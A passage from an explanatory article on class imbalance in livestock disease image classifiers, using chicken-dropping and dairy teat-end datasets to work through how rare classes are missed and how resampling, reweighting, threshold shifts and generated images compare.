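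The confidence scores did not reveal these problems. On iOS they averaged about 94 percent, and even for M2P, where the app was right in only two of seven attempts, the average was 93.8 percent. On Android the average was about 54 percent, although both phones ran the same trained network, converted into different file formats.

Merging the grades into two classes, healthy or thickened skin against everything else, raised agreement to a kappa of 0.74 on iOS and 0.65 on Android. Each merged class has more examples, and the app no longer has to separate grades that look alike. Two classes may be enough for deciding which cows to examine, but they don't distinguish an active ulcer from a chronic growth.

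The team recommended collecting more M2 and M2P lesions. Under the sample-size formula, a test set needs 139 active ulcers (M2) to measure a sensitivity of 90 percent to within 5 points. M2 made up 17 of the 530 labelled examples, or about 3 percent. At that rate, finding 139 would require more than 4,300 labelled feet for testing alone, about eight times the whole dataset.

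## What happens to a rare disease in an unbalanced training set?

A rare disease is hard for a classifier to learn both because it has few pictures and because other classes outnumber it. The imbalance hurts learning because training adds up the loss over all pictures, and most of that loss comes from the common classes.

Newcastle disease is the rare class in Machuve and colleagues' Tanzanian dataset of chicken-dropping photographs. In the larger part of the dataset, animal health professionals labelled 2,276 photographs as salmonella, 2,103 as coccidiosis, 2,057 as healthy and 376 as Newcastle disease, which is 5.5 percent of the 6,812 total.

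### How the common classes dominate training

A new four-class network gives every class a share of about 0.25, whatever the picture. The training program calculates the gradient, which is the change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. With softmax and cross-entropy loss, a picture pushes a class's score up by 1 − p if it belongs to that class and down by p if it doesn't, where p is the share the network gave the class.

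At the start of training, each of the 376 Newcastle pictures pushes the Newcastle score up by 0.75, for a total of 282, while each of the other 6,436 pictures pushes it down by 0.25, for a total of 1,609. The score therefore falls for all pictures alike, before the network has learned anything about droppings. It stops falling when the two totals are equal, at about 355 each. This happens when p, the predicted probability of Newcastle, is 0.055, which is the share of Newcastle pictures in the collection.

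At that point the network has learned only how common each class is. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) calls this stage the optimal constant solution because it is the best a network can do if it must give the same output for every image. The paper derives this stage exactly for simple linear networks trained on classes of unequal size, and finds that it strongly biases their early predictions towards the majority class.

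In the Tanzanian example, the loss on a Newcastle picture doubles during this stage, from −ln(0.25) = 1.39 to −ln(0.055) = 2.90. Training still seems to be going well, because the average loss drops from 1.39 to 1.25.

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, measured the same effect in a network with 60 examples of one class for each example of the other. Within the first pass through the data, recall for the common class rose to 100 percent and recall for the rare class fell to zero. They also derived a condition for when a small training step improves the rare class:

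1 + C·cos α > 0

C is the length of the common class's gradient divided by the length of the rare class's gradient. Early in training, it is roughly the ratio of the class sizes. α is the angle between the two gradients, and cos α is negative when a change that helps one class hurts the other. When the classes are equal in size, C is about 1, and the condition holds unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With C = 5.5, about the ratio of healthy to Newcastle pictures, the condition fails once the angle exceeds about 100 degrees. With C = 60, it fails at 91 degrees, so training favours the common class in almost any conflict between the two.

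Training in small batches adds a second difficulty. A random batch of 32 pictures from the Tanzanian dataset contains about two of droppings from birds with Newcastle disease on average, and one batch in six contains none. Two pictures are a poor sample of the disease, so the direction in which they move the model's weights varies much more from batch to batch than the direction from the other 30. Francazi and colleagues showed that this noise hinders learning of the rare class even after a correction gives both classes gradients of equal length.

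The rare class starts to improve later. As the network gets better at the common classes, their pictures produce smaller gradients, so the rare pictures contribute a larger share of the total. This takes time, and many teams stop training when results on the validation set no longer improve. Machuve and colleagues stopped after ten passes without improvement. Common classes also make up most of a validation set, so such a rule can end training while the rare class is still improving, though their results don't show that this happened.

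### Where the doubtful cases go

Longer training does not remove the influence of class frequencies altogether. A network that minimises cross-entropy perfectly would combine the evidence in the picture with the frequency of each class in the training set. For Newcastle disease against healthy, its shares would satisfy

Newcastle share / healthy share = (376 / 2,057) × L

where L is how many times more often droppings look like this in Newcastle disease than in healthy birds. Statisticians call the frequencies a prior, because they express what the network would answer before seeing the picture.

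Suppose a greenish dropping has L = 3 and the other two diseases have been ruled out. The right-hand side is 0.55, so the network gives Newcastle disease a probability of 0.35 and labels the dropping healthy. If the network had trained on equal numbers of each class, that probability would be 0.75. With the Tanzanian frequencies, a dropping must look at least 5.5 times as typical of Newcastle disease as of a healthy bird before the network predicts the disease.

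For a dropping with L = 1,000, the prior makes no practical difference. Imbalance therefore does the most harm where two classes look alike. Better image features reduce this harm because they leave fewer doubtful cases for the network to misclassify.

Leaning towards the common class minimizes mistakes if the classifier will meet the diseases in the same proportions as in training. The Tanzanian proportions are a poor guide to how common the diseases are on farms. According to *Machine Learning Dataset for Poultry Diseases Diagnostics* (2021), the public record of the 6,812 photographs, the team inoculated chickens with Newcastle disease and salmonella and then photographed their droppings. The 5.5 percent reflects the number of photographs this produced. Leaning towards the common class also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but few poultry farmers would accept a missed outbreak of Newcastle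 disease in exchange for one fewer false alarm.

### Outnumbered or simply scarce?

A class can be rare relative to the other classes, as with 376 Newcastle disease pictures against about 2,000 in each other class. It can also be rare in absolute terms, since 376 pictures, or 21, may be too few to show the different forms that a disease takes. A dataset with 20,000 Newcastle pictures and 110,000 of each other class would have much the same ratio but would probably miss few of those forms.

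Suppose one in 20 cases of a disease shows an unusual sign. If the training set has 21 independent cases of the disease, there is a 34 percent chance (0.95²¹) that none of them shows it. Deleting pictures of healthy animals to balance the classes would not change that chance.

If the 376 Newcastle photographs came from independent cases, they would be plenty by this reckoning, since about 19 would show the sign. But the Tanzanian record does not give the number of inoculated birds. If the photographs came from only ten birds, there would be a 60 percent chance that no bird had the sign. According to the record, the photographs were also taken within three days, so they can't show what droppings look like in the second week of an outbreak.

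An experiment can tell relative from absolute rarity by changing one and holding the other fixed, with the same test set throughout:

- Keep all the Newcastle training pictures and cut each other class to the same number. If Newcastle recall rises, the ratio was doing harm.
- Keep the ratio and shrink every class together, for example to a half and then a quarter. If Newcastle recall falls steeply, the number of pictures matters, and more would probably help.
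- Cut coccidiosis to the size of the Newcastle class and leave the rest alone. If coccidiosis recall stays high, Newcastle disease is harder to recognise for some reason besides its numbers.

Each version needs several random draws, as a learning curve does. The first comparison is also flawed because it reduces the number of healthy droppings as well as changing the ratio, so the network may start to classify healthy birds as sick. Newcastle precision therefore has to be reported along with recall.

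The AUC is a simpler clue because it depends only on how the classifier ranks pictures. A prior that lowers every Newcastle score in the same way barely changes that ranking. If the AUC for Newcastle disease is high and recall is low, the network can probably recognise the disease but gives it scores too low for it to be predicted, which suggests relative rarity. If both are low, the network has not learned what the disease looks like.

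### Newcastle disease in the Tanzanian study

Machuve and colleagues also had a smaller set of 1,255 photographs with PCR results: 373 of coccidiosis, 349 of salmonella, 347 of healthy birds and 186 of Newcastle disease. PCR covered only 16 percent of the samples. The team added the PCR-labelled pictures to the training data and tested only on farm-labelled pictures, to match the conditions in which a classifier would be used in the field. Newcastle disease accounted for at most 487 of the training and validation pictures and 75 of the 1,364 test pictures.

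The team compared a baseline convolutional network trained from scratch with four networks pretrained on ImageNet. The paper's supplement, *Datasheets for Dataset*, gives precision and recall for each class, and the counts in this table follow from those figures. The last row shows a hypothetical classifier that labels every picture from the other classes correctly but never assigns the label "Newcastle".

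| Network | Accuracy | Newcastle calls | Correct calls | Recall | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.1% | 51 | 9 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| VGG16 | 95.0% | 74 | 57 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| InceptionV3 | 94.9% | 47 | 47 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.0% | 70 | 66 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Xception | 98.2% | 66 | 65 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
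| Never "Newcastle" | 94.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0.75 |

A classifier that missed every Newcastle case but labeled all other pictures correctly would score 94.5 percent, because 1,289 of the 1,364 test pictures show something else. InceptionV3 scored half a point more. A classifier with about 95 percent accuracy on this mix of classes could therefore be finding most Newcastle cases or none of them.

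The paper's main table lists Newcastle disease F1 values of 0.94 for MobileNetV2 and 0.98 for Xception, the two best networks. Those are the precision values from the supplement, so they seem to have ended up in the wrong column. The F1 values calculated from precision and recall are lower, at 0.91 and 0.92.

InceptionV3 apparently predicted Newcastle disease only when the image left little doubt, as one would expect if its prior favored the more common classes. All 47 of its Newcastle predictions were correct, but it missed 28 cases. It must have classified at least seven of those as healthy, given its number of wrong "healthy" predictions.

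The baseline failed in another way. It labelled 51 pictures as Newcastle, not far below the true number of 75, but 42 of those labels were wrong. Picking 51 test pictures at random would have found about three cases, and the baseline found nine. It had barely learned what Newcastle droppings look like, and lowering the threshold for predicting the disease would have produced mostly false alarms.

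The pretrained networks learned from the same imbalanced collection, yet MobileNetV2 found 66 cases, so neither the ratio nor the number of pictures made failure inevitable. Better starting features probably left fewer ambiguous images of droppings whose classification depended on the prior. But the networks also differed in other ways, including augmentation and batch size, which may have contributed to the result. Machuve and colleagues did not vary the class sizes, so their results can't show how much of the remaining error is due to relative rarity.

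VGG16 and InceptionV3 both had an F1 of 0.77, but VGG16 found ten more cases and raised 17 false alarms, while InceptionV3 raised none. Anyone choosing between them needs to see precision and recall separately.

The top networks' results are too close to rank. MobileNetV2 and Xception differ by only one in how many of the 75 Newcastle pictures they identified correctly. The 95 percent interval for recall is about 78 to 94 percent for MobileNetV2 and about 51 to 74 percent for InceptionV3. Both intervals would be wider if several of the pictures came from the same birds, which seems likely for an inoculated group.

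### Later studies of the same photographs

Other teams have since trained classifiers on these pictures, and the classifiers are generally still weak at recognising Newcastle disease. In *Lightweight Model for Poultry Disease Detection from Fecal Images*, Islam, Hassan and colleagues (2025) combined the PCR-labelled and farm-labelled sets into 8,067 pictures, 562 of them of Newcastle disease. They used fixed formulas to measure colour and texture, then passed the measurements to a small, non-convolutional neural network that runs without a graphics processor.

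Overall accuracy was about 95 percent, but recall for Newcastle disease was 0.85, compared with 0.96 or 0.97 for the other three classes. Newcastle precision was 0.91. In the paper's account, the model also classified 97 of the 111 Newcastle test images correctly, which would make recall 0.87, so the two recall figures may come from different runs. The team attributed the Newcastle errors to class imbalance and to the visual similarity of the diseases. Both explanations fit the mechanism above, in which imbalance matters most where classes look alike.

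Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy Recognition Method for Diseased Chicken Feces*, used the same 8,067 pictures but deliberately made some blurred, noisy, too bright or too dark. ResNet50 found 84.5 percent of the Newcastle cases from the pictures alone, with 82 percent precision, and a modified version found 88.8 percent. The team then added four animal husbandry experts' written descriptions of each dropping's colour, shape and moisture. Their best model using both pictures and text found every Newcastle case, with 91.8 percent precision.

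That perfect recall is hard to attribute to the classifier. A farmer who can get an expert to describe the dropping already has much of the help the tool is meant to provide. The team had also expanded the 562 Newcastle disease pictures to about 2,300 by rotating, flipping and brightening them before splitting the data, so altered copies of the same photograph could be in both the training and test sets.

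Judging by the per-class figures, every remaining error was a coccidiosis dropping labelled as Newcastle disease. With the classes nearly equal, the model no longer missed the rare disease but predicted it too often. A larger prior for Newcastle disease would produce a shift in that direction, although the text descriptions changed at the same time as the model.

The University of Georgia (2025) described a screening tool trained on the 6,812 farm-labelled pictures. The university called all of them PCR-verified, although only the separate set of 1,255 has PCR labels. The chosen network, EfficientNet-B0, had an accuracy of 99.1 percent and a Newcastle precision of 1.00, compared with 98.5 percent and 0.88 for the slightly larger EfficientNet-B1.

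A classifier can have a precision of 1.00 and still miss cases, as InceptionV3 did. However, EfficientNet-B0's overall accuracy limits how many Newcastle cases it could have missed. Its error rate was 0.9 percent, and Newcastle images made up 5.5 percent of the collection. If the test set had the same mix of classes and every error were a missed Newcastle case, its Newcastle recall would be 84 percent. Any other spread of errors would give a higher recall. This bound is useful when a study omits recall, but only at very high accuracy, because at 95 percent accuracy the same calculation allows a recall below 10 percent.

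Combining collections is another way to get more pictures, but it eases the shortage of Newcastle cases only if the added pictures show new birds. *FecalFed* (2026) adds two public collections from Roboflow Universe, a site for sharing image datasets, to the Tanzanian pictures, for a total of 16,513 images before cleaning. The paper describes undocumented contamination of public datasets as a main obstacle to reliable agricultural AI.

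### Leaving Newcastle disease out

One way to get balanced classes is to drop the rare one. Pranta (2025), in *Accessible AI-powered poultry disease diagnostics*, trained a web tool on the 6,436 farm-labelled Tanzanian pictures that remained after leaving out the 376 of Newcastle disease. Pranta names Newcastle disease in the introduction among the infections that cause serious economic losses, but doesn't explain why it was left out. Pranta presents the balance between the remaining classes as an advantage that makes special sampling or weighting unnecessary.

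The tool uses MobileNetV2 to turn a photograph into 1,280 numbers. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, then uses those numbers to choose among coccidiosis, salmonella and healthy. Test accuracy was 96.2 percent, and recall for each class was 96 to 98 percent.

The tool must give a dropping from a bird with Newcastle disease one of its three labels, none of which is Newcastle. Its recall for the disease is therefore zero, but the test could not show this because it contained no Newcastle pictures. If the tool were tested on the original four-class mix and kept its accuracy on the other classes, its overall accuracy would fall only to about 91 percent, while its balanced accuracy would fall from 0.97 to 0.73. Pranta compares the tool's 96.2 percent accuracy with that of Machuve and colleagues' Xception network, but Xception had a harder task because it also had to recognise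 a fourth class.

The consequences of an error depend on which wrong label the tool assigns. Its instructions say that a farmer can act on a prediction without consulting a veterinarian if confidence is at least 95 percent, and should consult one otherwise. They also recommend a laboratory test for any predicted disease. If the tool labels a dropping from a bird with Newcastle disease "healthy" with 96 percent confidence, the farmer gets no advice to call a veterinarian or send a sample, and the infectious bird stays in the flock.

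A label of "coccidiosis" is less dangerous, since it should at least lead to a laboratory test. But Machuve and colleagues used separate PCR primers (short pieces of DNA that determine what the test detects) for each disease, so a test with the coccidiosis primers would not detect the Newcastle virus. The result might be negative and prompt further tests, or positive because the bird has both infections.

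High confidence is no safeguard here, because the tool's percentages only compare the three available labels. (Diseases outside the class list are a problem for every classifier, but here the developer had pictures of one and removed them.)

A dataset can also leave out certain images rather than a whole disease. *FecalFed* discards any image marked with more than one disease, because its classifier must give each image a single label. Mixed infections are therefore missing from both training and testing, even though farm birds can have them.

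### Rough teat ends in dairy cows

Teat-end scoring in dairy cattle has an even smaller rare class. Milking machines can thicken the skin around the teat opening, which raises the risk of mastitis. Veterinarians score this thickening as 1 (no ring), 2 (a smooth ring), 3 (a rough ring) or 4 (a very rough ring). *Separable Confident Transductive Learning for Dairy Cows Teat-End Condition Classification* tested 17 pretrained networks on this task, with the aim of finding teats with scores of 3 and 4, which are less common.

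The table gives recall for the four networks with the highest overall accuracy.

| Score | Training pictures | Test pictures | DenseNet161 | DenseNet201 | NasNetLarge | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no ring | 450 | 149 | 84% | 85% | 87% | 87% |
| 2, smooth ring | 491 | 163 | 75% | 77% | 71% | 72% |
| 3, rough ring | 187 | 62 | 61% | 63% | 74% | 71% |
| 4, very rough ring | 21 | 6 | 17% | 0% | 17% | 50% |
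| Overall accuracy | | | 75.5% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 77.6% |

DenseNet201 and NasNetLarge had the same overall accuracy, but NasNetLarge found 46 of the 62 rough rings (score 3) and DenseNet201 found 39. DenseNet201 also missed all six very rough rings (score 4). A classifier that graded every score 1 and 2 correctly but never assigned a 3 or 4 would be 82 percent accurate, more than any of these networks, yet it would miss every rough and very rough ring.

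GoogLeNet found three of the six teats with very rough rings, and the team took this 50 percent as a sign that their method can handle unbalanced classes. The 95 percent interval for that figure is about 12 to 88 percent, and the interval for DenseNet201, which found none of the six, reaches 46 percent, so the two networks may be equally good at finding very rough rings. GoogLeNet was also the best of 17 networks on these same test pictures, which the method had used without their labels during training.

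The results help to separate the effects of relative and absolute rarity. During training, the team weighted each class in inverse proportion to its size, so a mistake on a score 4 picture counted about 23 times as much as one on a score 2 picture. This cancels the 491 to 21 ratio between the two classes in the loss, yet the four networks each found only zero to three of the six very rough rings in the test set. Absolute rarity is therefore the likelier cause, because 21 training pictures may be too few to show what a very rough ring looks like, though six test pictures are weak evidence.

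An earlier study on the same two farms, published by NMC (2021), a mastitis control organisation, complicates this. Score 4, which denotes very rough rings, accounted for 28 of 1,550 pictures, and overall accuracy was just 47 percent. The AUC for score 4 was nevertheless 0.92 (interval 0.80 to 0.99). The network usually ranked teats with very rough rings above other teats, so it had learned something about them from very few examples.

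The classifier performed worst on score 2, even though that class had the most images. Its AUC there was 0.54, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Score 2 describes a smooth ring, which lies between no ring and a rough one, and both boundaries are matters of judgement.

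## Which remedies for class imbalance work?

Most remedies for class imbalance make a classifier predict the rare disease more often, so it detects more true cases but also produces more false alarms. Lowering the decision threshold has much the same effect without retraining. A few remedies also help a network tell the diseases apart, but this benefit is less consistent.

The worked examples use two classes from the farm-labelled Tanzanian photographs: 2,057 of healthy droppings and 376 of Newcastle disease, a ratio of 5.47 to 1.

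### Changing the training pictures

Oversampling repeats pictures of the rare class until the classes are equal in size. Each pass through the data would include every healthy picture once and every Newcastle picture five or six times. The repeats show no new droppings, so the network may memorise the existing pictures.

Undersampling deletes pictures of the common classes. Cutting each of the four Tanzanian classes to 376 pictures would leave 1,504 of the 6,812 and discard 78 percent of the collection. The network would train on a less varied set of healthy droppings and would probably misclassify more of them as diseased.

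*A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) tested oversampling and undersampling on two-class problems built from photographs of plants, insects and animals. When the smaller class made up 1 percent of the data, undersampling left only 188 to 249 training pictures of 80 to 125 species. Both methods scored between 50 and 59 percent on balanced tests, where guessing gives 50. The paper suggests that oversampling failed because the network overfitted the repeated pictures.

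SMOTE, short for synthetic minority oversampling technique, makes new examples instead of copies. It takes a rare example x and a similar one x′ from the same class, and creates a point somewhere between them:

new example = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

Interpolating between the pixels of two images would superimpose one dropping on the other. *Benchmarking Class Imbalance Mitigation Strategies Across Deep CNN Architectures* (Ahmad, Khubaib and Altowaijri, 2026) therefore interpolates between the lists of features that a pretrained network produces. Even then, a point between two real cases may not match any dropping that a chicken could produce, or may look more like another disease. A related method, Balanced MixUp, blends two training images and their labels, and picks images from rare classes more often than random sampling would.

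### Changing the loss

Class weights leave the pictures alone and multiply the loss on each one by a number that depends on its class. The usual choice is inverse frequency, which *ReclAIm* (2025), a system for monitoring medical image classifiers, gives as

weight of class i = n / (K × nᵢ)

where n is the total number of pictures, K the number of classes and nᵢ the number of pictures in class i. For the two Tanzanian classes, Newcastle disease gets 2,433 / (2 × 376) = 3.24 and healthy gets 2,433 / (2 × 2,057) = 0.59. A Newcastle picture therefore counts 5.5 times as much as a healthy one.

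On average this has the same effect as oversampling, and it has the same weakness, that a few pictures have a lot of influence. In the teat-end study, one mislabelled picture of a very rough ring would have counted about as much as 23 pictures of smooth rings.

Class-balanced weights are gentler. They assume that each additional picture of a class overlaps more with those already collected, so its value shrinks. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) gives the "effective number" of pictures in a class of n as (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), and the weight is proportional to its inverse:

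weight ∝ (1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ)

The constant β lies between 0 and 1, and the researcher chooses it.

| β | Effective number, Newcastle | Effective number, healthy | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98 | 100 | 1.02 |
| 0.999 | 314 | 872 | 2.8 |
| 0.9999 | 369 | 1,859 | 5.0 |

Depending on β, the same formula can leave the imbalance almost untouched or correct nearly all of it. The data don't determine β directly, so a team has to try several values on validation pictures. Despite its name, the effective number doesn't account for how many animals the pictures show, so a class of 376 photographs gets the same weight whether they come from 376 birds or from ten.

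Focal loss depends on how difficult a picture is rather than on the size of its class. If p is the share that the network gives to the correct class, the loss is

−α(1 − p)^γ ln(p)

where γ is usually 2 and α is an optional class weight. Leaving α aside, a healthy dropping with p = 0.9 has an ordinary loss of 0.105, which focal loss cuts to 0.001. A Newcastle dropping with p = 0.35 goes from 1.05 to 0.44. The difficult picture counted ten times as much as the easy one before, and now counts about 420 times as much.

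Focal loss gives more weight to difficult images, which helps a rare disease only if its images are the difficult ones. A healthy dropping mislabelled "Newcastle" also counts as difficult for as long as the network correctly classifies it as healthy. The usual class weight, α, can also be misleading. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* lists the standard value for the rare class as 0.25, which by the usual convention leaves 0.75 for the common class. A team that copies this value gives the rare class a third of the common class's weight, although the paper itself tuned α by cross-validation.

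### Changing the decision

Logit adjustment removes the part of the log odds that comes from the class frequencies. The log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is now the predicted probability of the rare class. For the two Tanzanian classes, the adjustment adds ln(2,057 / 376) = 1.70 to the log odds of Newcastle disease.

The greenish dropping from the previous section had a probability of 0.35, or log odds of −0.60. Adding 1.70 raises the log odds to 1.10, a probability of 0.75, which is the same as after training on equal numbers of each class. Balanced softmax, a version of this method, includes the class frequencies in the scores during training and leaves them out afterwards.

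Moving the decision threshold is even simpler. If the program labels a dropping "Newcastle" whenever the original probability exceeds 376 / 2,433 = 0.155, instead of 0.5, it assigns the same labels as the logit shift. The displayed probability remains 0.35.

The threshold can also reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the program should predict the disease at any probability above 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. This assumes the probabilities are accurate for the farm in question, where the disease may be much rarer than in the training set.

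Neither method can improve how the classifier ranks photographs, so neither would have fixed Machuve and colleagues' baseline network. A threshold chosen on a few cases is also unstable. With 20 validation cases, a threshold that detects 95 percent of them is just below the second-lowest score, so two unusual photographs can determine it.

Combining remedies can correct the same imbalance twice. In theory, a network trained with inverse-frequency weights already includes the 1.70, and adding it again would give the greenish dropping a probability of 0.94. However, an older comparison found that real networks don't always follow the theory.

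### What controlled comparisons found

*A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2018) was long the main evidence for oversampling. The researchers removed images from three standard datasets to create different degrees of imbalance, then tested several remedies on balanced test sets. On the two simpler datasets, of handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, oversampling gave the best AUC in almost every case and did not cause overfitting. Undersampling often did worse than no correction. Dividing the outputs by the original class frequencies improved accuracy, particularly after oversampling, so repeating images had apparently not removed all the bias.

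ImageNet was an exception. When 900 of its 1,000 classes had one-hundredth as many images as the other 100, the average AUC in three runs ranged from 90.1 to 90.7 without correction and from 88.2 to 88.4 with oversampling. The team cautioned that such differences could come from variation between runs. It trained all its networks from random weights, unlike most livestock classifiers today.

*MONICA* (2024) compared more than 30 methods on medical images. One test used eight kinds of skin lesion, with 10,322 training images and 100 times as many in the largest class as in the smallest. The test set had 100 images per class. The last column is balanced accuracy, calculated here from the paper's figures for the three groups.

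| Method | Two commonest classes | Three middle classes | Three rarest classes | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.0% | 60.7% | 38.3% | 56.9% |
| Resampling | 69.5% | 61.3% | 49.3% | 58.9% |
| Class weights | 68.0% | 55.3% | 53.7% | 57.9% |
| Focal loss | 73.5% | 54.0% | 44.3% | 55.3% |
| Class-balanced focal loss | 71.0% | 57.7% | 52.7% | 59.1% |
| Balanced softmax | 62.5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 58.9% |
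| Retrained final layer | 74.5% | 59.7% | 55.7% | 61.9% |
| Noise on class scores | 57.5% | 63.3% | 71.3% | 64.9% |

Balanced softmax correctly classified 68 more images of the rarest lesions than no correction did, but 52 fewer of the other images. The net gain was 16 images out of 800, which could be due to chance. Resampling, class weights and both kinds of focal loss also produced large gains for rare lesions and little change overall.

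Final-layer retraining first trains the whole network on the images without rebalancing, then freezes every layer except the last and trains that one on balanced batches. It raised accuracy on the rarest lesions by 17 points and lowered it on the most common ones by 4.5. This would take little extra work for livestock projects, since many already train only a final layer. The noise method adds noise to the class scores during training, with more for rare classes, and also retrains the classifier. It had the highest accuracy on the rarest lesions but the lowest on the most common.

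Correction helped more when the imbalance was worse. With a ratio of 500 to 1, balanced softmax raised balanced accuracy from 41.8 to 49.8 percent. The ratio in the Tanzanian dataset is only 5.5 to 1, so gains that large seem unlikely there.

In a larger comparison in August 2026, Ahmad and colleagues tested 16 remedies on six pretrained networks with 25,331 skin photographs, applying each remedy only to the training pictures. For EfficientNet-B0, a small network, the F1 was 0.649 with no correction, 0.648 with oversampling, 0.590 with undersampling and 0.663 with cost-sensitive weights. Focal loss reached 0.760, SMOTE 0.771 and Balanced MixUp 0.808. Across the six networks, SMOTE had the best average rank, and adding pictures from a generative model had the worst, 16th out of 17.

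These figures suggest that SMOTE and Balanced MixUp do more than shift errors between classes, but the scores may not reflect performance on the rare lesions. The paper describes the scores as macro averages, yet in 11 of the 17 rows for EfficientNet-B0, recall equals accuracy to four decimal places. The two are always equal when recall is averaged in proportion to class size, and would be unlikely to match so often otherwise. Half the photographs show ordinary moles, so an average weighted this way would depend mostly on how well the model recognises moles.

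The statistics are also inconsistent. The paper reports a chi-square of 18.72 with 16 degrees of freedom and p = 0.0022, but the p-value for that chi-square is about 0.28. The published average ranks imply a chi-square of at least 38, which would be significant. If the ranks are correct, the remedies differ, though the evidence comes from only one collection of photographs.

### Is it better not to correct at all?

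The main argument against rebalancing is that it distorts probabilities. A network trained on equal numbers of images from each class behaves as if every class were equally common. For the greenish dropping, it reports a probability of 75 percent, when the class proportions in the training collection support 35 percent. A probability that should be 78 percent becomes 95 percent, which matters if a program tells farmers to act on any prediction above 95 percent.

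*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on original data with the same models trained after oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE, using ten sets of clinical records covering 605,842 patients. AUC hardly changed, with typical differences of −0.002, −0.004 and −0.01. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, typically worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

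One of their models is a neural network that predicts diabetes in 253,680 American adults, 13.9 percent of whom reported having it. The ratio of adults who didn't report diabetes to those who did is 6.2 to 1, close to the Newcastle ratio.

| Training data | AUC | Brier score | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.098 | −0.09 |
| Oversampled | 0.82 | 0.173 | −1.71 |
| Undersampled | 0.82 | 0.183 | −1.83 |
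| SMOTE | 0.80 | 0.160 | −1.47 |

A model that predicted the same 13.9 percent probability for every adult would have a Brier score of 0.120. All three corrected models scored worse, although they still ranked people nearly as well as before. The calibration intercept shows roughly how far the predicted log odds are from the correct ones, and a negative value means they are too high. In theory, full rebalancing should produce an error of ln(86.1 / 13.9) = 1.82, which is very close to what oversampling and undersampling produced.

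*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a study of tree-based models, found that subtracting this regular shift removes the error after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE also changes what the rare class looks like. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) summarises simulations in which models not corrected for class imbalance were always at least as well calibrated as corrected ones, and recalibration could not always repair the damage. The review also found that none of its 71 empirical studies had measured calibration, so the usual evidence for SMOTE could not have revealed the problem.

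Supporters of correction can reply that most of this evidence comes from tables of clinical measurements. A model fitted to blood pressure and age is given its features, whereas an image network has to learn them, and a rare disease may have too little influence on which features it learns. Buda and colleagues found that oversampling improved AUC, which changing the threshold cannot do. *DAL* (2026), which proposes a new loss for medical images, cites a systematic study in which losses designed for imbalance consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. Even *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* concludes that SMOTE's better ranking usually justifies its small loss of calibration, which conflicts with the results of Andersen and colleagues.

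The disagreement depends on whether imbalance has damaged the classifier's ranking of images or only moved the cutoff. In a frozen pretrained network, imbalance can affect only the final layer. This is consistent with Valerio and Ticona's finding that dropping the class weights barely changed macro-F1. Damage to the features is more plausible in a network trained from scratch or fine-tuned throughout.

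A team can check this by training the network once with correction and once without, then comparing the AUC for the rare disease. If the two are about equal, the uncorrected network with a lower threshold is better because it finds as many cases and its probabilities are easier to interpret. If correction clearly raises the AUC, the team should keep it and then recalibrate the probabilities on pictures with the original class proportions.

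### Can generated pictures stand in for real cases?

Neither reweighting nor ordinary augmentation adds new cases to a rare class. Generative models seem to offer more because they produce images of individual animals that don't exist.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other: one turns random numbers into pictures, and the other learns to distinguish those pictures from real photographs. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures, and can then generate new ones from pure noise or from a partly blurred photograph. Many are pretrained on huge general image collections, so a few examples of a disease may be enough to adapt them.

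Much of the appeal of synthetic images is that each one takes less time to make than a photograph. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues needed about four hours to stage and photograph 8 to 16 usable pictures of simulated human injuries for *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026). Each of their generative models could produce at least 2,000 pictures per class in under 48 hours on one graphics processor.

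The team had 362 real pictures of 211 people and mannequins, and kept each person's pictures together in either the training or the validation set. For five kinds of injury, it used various generators to expand the training set to 2,000 pictures per class, then tested only on real photographs. No generator consistently beat AugMix, an ordinary augmentation method that alters existing pictures.

With a ResNet50 classifier, the three methods that altered real photographs averaged 4 to 7 points more recall than AugMix over the five tasks, while the four that generated pictures from scratch averaged 2 to 14 points less. Results on single tasks ranged from 27 points below AugMix to 33 points above it, but much of that range is probably noise because each task had only about 110 validation pictures. On haemorrhage, OpenAI's image generator gave the best result of any method when used with one classifier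 but fell 15 points below AugMix with another.

The researchers also looked for the reasons and found that one generator had partly memorised its training photographs and produced near-copies. Others produced images that didn't resemble the real injuries, with wrong anatomy or irrelevant scenes. Even the good images tended to be too easy to classify. When the team picked about 50 of the best from each of several generators, classifiers trained on real photographs recognised them with 11 to 45 percent higher recall than comparable real ones. For a cattle disease, the equivalent would be images of clean, well-lit cows covered in textbook nodules, which are probably the least useful for training a classifier.

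Other studies are more favourable to generated pictures. In *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026), adding them consistently improved detection of rare classes in a medical dataset and a product-defect dataset. Recall for the defects reached 0.66 with a twentyfold addition. Training on generated rare cases alone worked less well, and too many may distort training, according to the paper. *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (2025) reports better detection at low false-positive rates with pictures generated from a single example of each rare lesion.

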